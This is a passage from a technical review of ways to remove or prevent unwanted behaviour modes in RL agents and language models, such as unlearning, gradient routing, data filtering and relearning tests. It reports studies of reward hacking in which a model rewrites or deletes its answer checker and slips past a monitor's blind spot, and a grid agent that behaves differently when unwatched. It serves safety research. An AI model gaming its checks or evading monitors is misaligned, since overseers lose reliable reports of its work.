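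Some high forgetting scores were misleading. Two older methods scored 73.7 and 75.0 for forgetting impoliteness because the models had mostly stopped producing sensible text, and the judge could rate only 19 and 3 of their 250 answers, respectively. An agent that can no longer drive would also stop circling the checkpoint, so a test of removal has to measure useful skill too.

Unlearning for reinforcement-learning agents often has a weaker goal. *Data Duplication* (2025) equates forgetting an environment with performing worse in it. In *Reinforcement Unlearning* (2023), a grid-world agent earned less on one chosen path and still did well on others. But a lower score doesn't show that an agent has lost the old skill, and it is the wrong target for the racing agent, which should still drive well on the track where it used to circle.

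When an agent learns from recorded episodes, giving the unwanted episodes the worst possible rewards can harm its other behaviour, so *TrajDeleter* (2024) also trains the agent on the episodes worth keeping. *Data Duplication* describes an attack that exploits this kind of side effect, in which someone asks a developer to erase one environment in order to damage the agent's performance in a similar one.

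### Copying good behaviour into a fresh network

Lee and colleagues found that imitation did work when the imitating network started from random weights, which held no Korean to recover. This network also learned to reproduce the English-only model's outputs, but it then took about as long to learn Korean as the English-only model did.

Developers usually have no clean model to imitate, so the researchers used an unlearned model as the teacher. In several cases the student relearned the unwanted skill almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The student's resistance to relearning depended on the quality of the teacher. In arithmetic, one unlearning method produced a teacher that solved 62 per cent of the wanted problems and 6.8 per cent of the unwanted ones. Its student resisted relearning less well than the student of a teacher that solved 80 per cent and 1.3 per cent.

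Training a new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They replaced the unlearned weights θ with

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise and β sets its size. If α is 0, nothing changes, and if α and β are both 1, the network is entirely new. They then trained the damaged network to imitate the undamaged one. A larger α made relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as training from scratch on filtered data did, for 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

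The loss of useful skill was clearer in a more realistic experiment. Gemma-2-2B, an open model, scored 4.88 per cent lower on average on a general knowledge test after it had unlearned material related to biological and cyber weapons. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too briefly, on an amount of text equal to 0.015 per cent of its original training data.

These experiments used only language models, but a developer could apply the same method to the racing agent by training a new network to match the old one's action probabilities on safe laps. The new network would copy everything the old one did in those laps, so if the old one began to circle in one lap out of a thousand, the developer would have to find and discard that lap. The new network might also lose skills rarely needed on safe laps, such as recovering from a spin.

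### Confining the mode to parts that developers can delete

Ordinarily, every training example can change every weight. Gradient routing restricts which weights each example can change by zeroing its updates to the rest. If developers route examples of an exploit into one part of the network, they can delete that part after training.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, tried this on a small reinforcement-learning agent. The agent moves around a grid of 25 squares, with a diamond on one random square and a ghost on another, and an episode ends when it reaches either. The researchers want it to go to diamonds, but the training program has data on which of the two it reached in only some episodes, and the agent can tell which episodes those are.

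An ordinary agent received −1 for reaching a ghost if the program saw it do so, and +1 for any other finish. It learned to avoid ghosts when watched and to head for nearby ghosts when unwatched. The routed agent had two sub-networks, or experts, and a gate that mixed their outputs. Episodes that the program saw end at a diamond updated only the diamond expert, and those it saw end at a ghost updated only the ghost expert. Unseen episodes updated the whole network. The researchers then ran the agent with only the diamond expert, and it headed for diamonds even when unwatched. With labels for 5 per cent of the squares, it did about as well as the other methods with six times as many.

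In this rare case, researchers trained two modes into one reinforcement-learning agent from random weights and switched one off by design. The agent is tiny, though, and the researchers measured where it goes but not how much training it would take to make it pursue ghosts again.

Routing can also work on unlabelled examples. Once the removable part can produce a behaviour, the network makes smaller errors on further examples of it, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Inoculation prompting makes updates smaller for a similar reason.

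The relearning evidence comes from language models. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They then measured how much biology text each model needed to match a model trained on everything. The last column of the table shows that amount divided by the amount needed by a model that had seen no articles labelled as biology.

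| Method | Text needed to relearn, in tokens | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard unlearning | 13 million | 0.15 |
| Routing, then deletion | 92 million | 1.08 |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million | 1 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million | 1.08 |

The filtered models are the matched agents here, and by comparison with them, routing removed the knowledge while standard unlearning mostly hid it. Routing needed 6 per cent more computation to reach the same level on other subjects. It doesn't always remove knowledge this well. When Cloud and colleagues applied an earlier version of the method to fully labelled children's stories, the resulting model resisted relearning no better than one that had undergone standard unlearning, once they had corrected for general damage to the model.

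In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Each sensitive subject gets its own removable module, so one training run can take the place of training five separately filtered models. In a small version trained on stories, the combined model performed as well on retained topics as an ordinary model does after 95 per cent of its training. The figure for separate filtered models was 96 per cent. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens restored little of the removed subjects, about as little as in filtered models. The researchers expect that fine-tuning on much more data would partly restore the subjects, even in models never trained on them.

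*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied routing to reward hacking. Qwen3-8B, an open language model, solved arithmetic puzzles and also returned the program that checked its answers, so it could cheat by changing the check. An automatic monitor detected only one form of cheating, in which the model replaced the check with one that always passes. Training on flagged answers updated only the removable part of the model, while training on all other answers updated both that part and the part to be kept. The reward never depended on the monitor, so the model earned no extra reward by evading it.

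| Training | Share of answers that cheat |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged answers | About 26% |
| No routing, one part deleted | About 22% |
| Routing, before deletion | Up to 38% |
| Routing, after deletion | 1.6% |

Under the penalty, the model stopped replacing the check and instead deleted the rule requiring it to use each number once. The monitor didn't recognise this, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that the cheating had stopped. The routed model's success at honest puzzles rose by 16 to 19 percentage points (the paper gives both figures). But in a version where only half the puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting worked as well as routing.

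In a second experiment, Qwen3-32B learned by imitation from coding examples. Half of these contained hacks, and only a fifth of that half were labelled. After deletion, the model cheated on none of 99 test tasks, even when the prompt told it to. The original model and one trained only on honest examples each cheated on about 30 per cent. Routing therefore did more than undo the effect of the bad examples, perhaps by making the model less willing to follow that instruction. Ward and colleagues point out that developers may not want this. These figures measure how often the model cheats, not how much training would make it cheat again.

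Routing can also fail. If the agent starts using only the exploit, it produces no good behaviour to learn from. Useful skills may end up in the part that developers delete. Ward and colleagues reduce this risk by switching off the removable part during some of the training. Without that step, performance fell to near zero in two of six toy environments.

A related method trains the removable part on the bad behaviour first, freezes it during the main training, and then removes it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that, across nine set-ups, this method balanced suppressing unwanted traits with retaining useful ones better than inoculation prompting did, although the size of the advantage is uncertain.

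### Never learning the mode

Filtering works only if the developer can find the unwanted material. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that catches 98 per cent of hazardous biology material, but fewer than half of the documents it flags are hazardous, and using it discards more than 8 per cent of the training data. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the agent produces its own data by exploring. When Ward and colleagues discarded the episodes that a monitor flagged in toy environments, the resulting agents still cheated, almost always in ways the monitor couldn't detect.

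Developers can instead limit what the agent practises. This matters most in skill discovery, where an agent rewarded only for variety or movement may learn unsafe skills. Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, trained a four-legged robot with a method called URSA, in simulation and for five hours on real hardware. The developer writes a cost function that is positive only in unsafe states, such as when the robot isn't upright, and URSA requires every skill's expected total cost to be at most zero. It also stores only features recorded in safe states, and chooses the next skills to practise from near those features.

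URSA's skills covered four times as wide a range of joint positions as those of two comparison methods. This variety helped when the researchers disabled joints or legs. A robot choosing among URSA's skills did better than with either alternative in 5 of 9 simulated cases and 3 of 5 real ones. When whole legs failed, a method with only eight skills, all close to the best possible, did better than URSA.

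How well the constraint prevents unsafe skills depends on the cost function. Suppose the function assigns −1 to each safe step and +1 to each unsafe step. A skill that puts the robot on its back for one step in ten would still total well below zero, so the constraint would allow it. Assigning 0 to safe steps would rule that skill out. The program also trains its model of the world on every step, including unsafe ones, so the system may still learn a lot about falling. A rule that the robot must stay upright could also exclude a way of crawling it needs after severe damage.

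Writing down every unsafe state is hard, so Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, used videos. Their method, DoDont, typically needs four videos of good behaviour and four of bad. A small network learns to estimate the probability, p̂, that a movement from state s to state s′ comes from a good video. This probability then multiplies the movement reward described earlier:

r = p̂(s, s′) · (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

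If p̂ is 0.95 for a running step and 0.05 for an equally long roll, the roll receives about a nineteenth of the reward. A simulated four-legged robot learned to run upright when given videos of running as good examples and random movement as bad ones, while the unmodified method mainly taught it to roll. The running robot also covered more ground, so the guidance improved a useful skill in this case. Kim and colleagues report that the method also avoids hazardous areas and unsafe movements such as backflips. However, the formula gives a bad step very little reward instead of a penalty, and eight videos can't show every hazard.

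*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tried to shape a language model assistant's character from the start of pretraining. It inserted short first-person comments into about 10 per cent of the documents, including every one a classifier rated harmful. The comments evaluated each passage against a written set of values. Post-training then used chats in the same voice. In 3-billion-parameter models, the method lowered the rate of risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas by about 18 percentage points compared with ordinary pretraining. Adding the comments only at the end of pretraining brought no such improvement.

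This method gives the assistant a better default character, but it doesn't prevent the model from learning others, because the model still learns to predict the harmful documents. When the researchers trained the models further on chemistry lessons, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry examples brought it back to about 2 per cent. The models with early comments still made better choices in the dilemmas after the chemistry training, so their values lasted better than their refusals.

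### Testing whether the mode has gone

In the racing example, the matched agent could train for just as long on similar tracks where each checkpoint gives a reward only once per lap, so that circling earns nothing. The developers would also need a record of the original agent's ability to circle before its safety training, and of the conditions under which it could do so.

They can then run the retrained agent under every goal, target score and strategy code, or under a fine grid of values where z is continuous. Suppose it completes 300 laps without circling. If the true rate of circling per lap were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.01. A rate of about 1 per cent therefore can't be ruled out at 95 per cent confidence. In general, the limit is about 3/n after n clean trials. By this rule, a rate of up to 3 per cent is possible after the 99 clean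 tasks in Ward and colleagues' experiment, and lowering the limit to one in a million would require 3 million clean trials.

The bound assumes independent trials. If an agent always picks its most likely action, 300 laps from the same starting position may amount to little more than one trial. The bound also applies only to the mix of inputs the testers sampled. Suppose an agent has 1,000 strategy codes and circles every time under one of them. Testers who ran 300 laps, each with a random code, would miss that code with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74 per cent. They would find it by running each code once. An attacker who knows the code can use it every time, however rare it was in testing.

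Sweeping conditions also misses triggers in the situation. Testers can search for these by training a rival that is rewarded when the agent circles, or by optimising the track layout to make the agent circle. Li and colleagues' results with rewritten prompts suggest that even a short search finds failures that fixed tests miss. As a control, testers should run the same search with the same budget on the matched agent.

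Finally, they measure relearning by restoring the flawed reward for both agents and recording how much training each needs before it circles in, say, half of its laps. A ratio near 1 between the two amounts is evidence of removal, while a much lower ratio, such as the 0.15 for standard unlearning in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, is evidence of retention. Lee and colleagues retrained each model at several learning rates and reported the fastest recovery, which is sensible because an attacker would choose the best settings.

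An agent that still circles occasionally has a head start, as the coding model that went back to its hacks did. Testers can control for this by also teaching both agents from the same recordings of circling. Each measurement also needs several runs because models can collapse during training, as two of the three models trained without any safeguard did in Ward and colleagues' puzzle experiment.

As a further control, the testers could take an agent that they know can circle, train it only briefly to stop, and then run the test on it. The mode very probably survives such brief training, so if the test doesn't detect it, a clean result for any other agent means little.

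### The case for keeping unsafe modes

Exploiters are useful in training because an agent that has never faced an attack may have no defence against it. But the deployed agent doesn't need to be able to carry out the attack itself, so developers can keep the exploiters in separate networks, as in AlphaStar's league, and not deploy those networks.

If separate exploiters are too weak to find a strong agent's flaws, developers can start each one from a copy of the main agent, as ROA-Star's league sometimes does. They should then never copy the exploiter's weights back into the main agent. The main agent might still learn something about an attack by defending against it. The relearning test could measure how much by comparing the main agent with a matched agent that never faced that exploiter.

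The argument that an agent needs to know about bad behaviour in order to recognise it is harder to answer, and Minder and colleagues provide some support for it. Their models trained on harmful documents with comments did better on values and jailbreaks than models trained with those documents filtered out. When they kept the comments but did not train smaller models to predict the harmful text, those models followed the written values only about as closely as an ordinary model. The comments seem to have worked partly because the models also learned the harmful text.

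However, a model can recognise an exploit without carrying it out. The coding model that Beigi and colleagues studied could still explain its hacks after it had almost stopped using them. Developers could also put the knowledge in a separate monitor, although Ward and colleagues' experiments show the risk of penalising whatever a monitor flags when that monitor has a blind spot. Cloud and colleagues suggest watching for strong activity in the part of the network that holds a confined skill. To use this activity as an alarm, a developer could run a private copy with that part intact and release only the version without it.

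A capable agent might also reinvent a mode that its developers had removed, though this isn't automatic. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, on which reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used don't readily carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another. But if training continues with a flawed reward, removing the mode delays the exploit only for as long as a fresh agent would take to find it, so the developers have to fix the reward as well.

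An agent with fixed weights can't relearn an exploit through training, but a good planner might still work one out from its current situation. Removing an exploit therefore achieves more when the exploit was hard to find. Erasing circling gains little if the racing agent can rediscover it within a few games. The attack that beats KataGo took a great deal of computation to find, so an agent that had truly lost a skill of that kind would be unlikely to find it again by chance.
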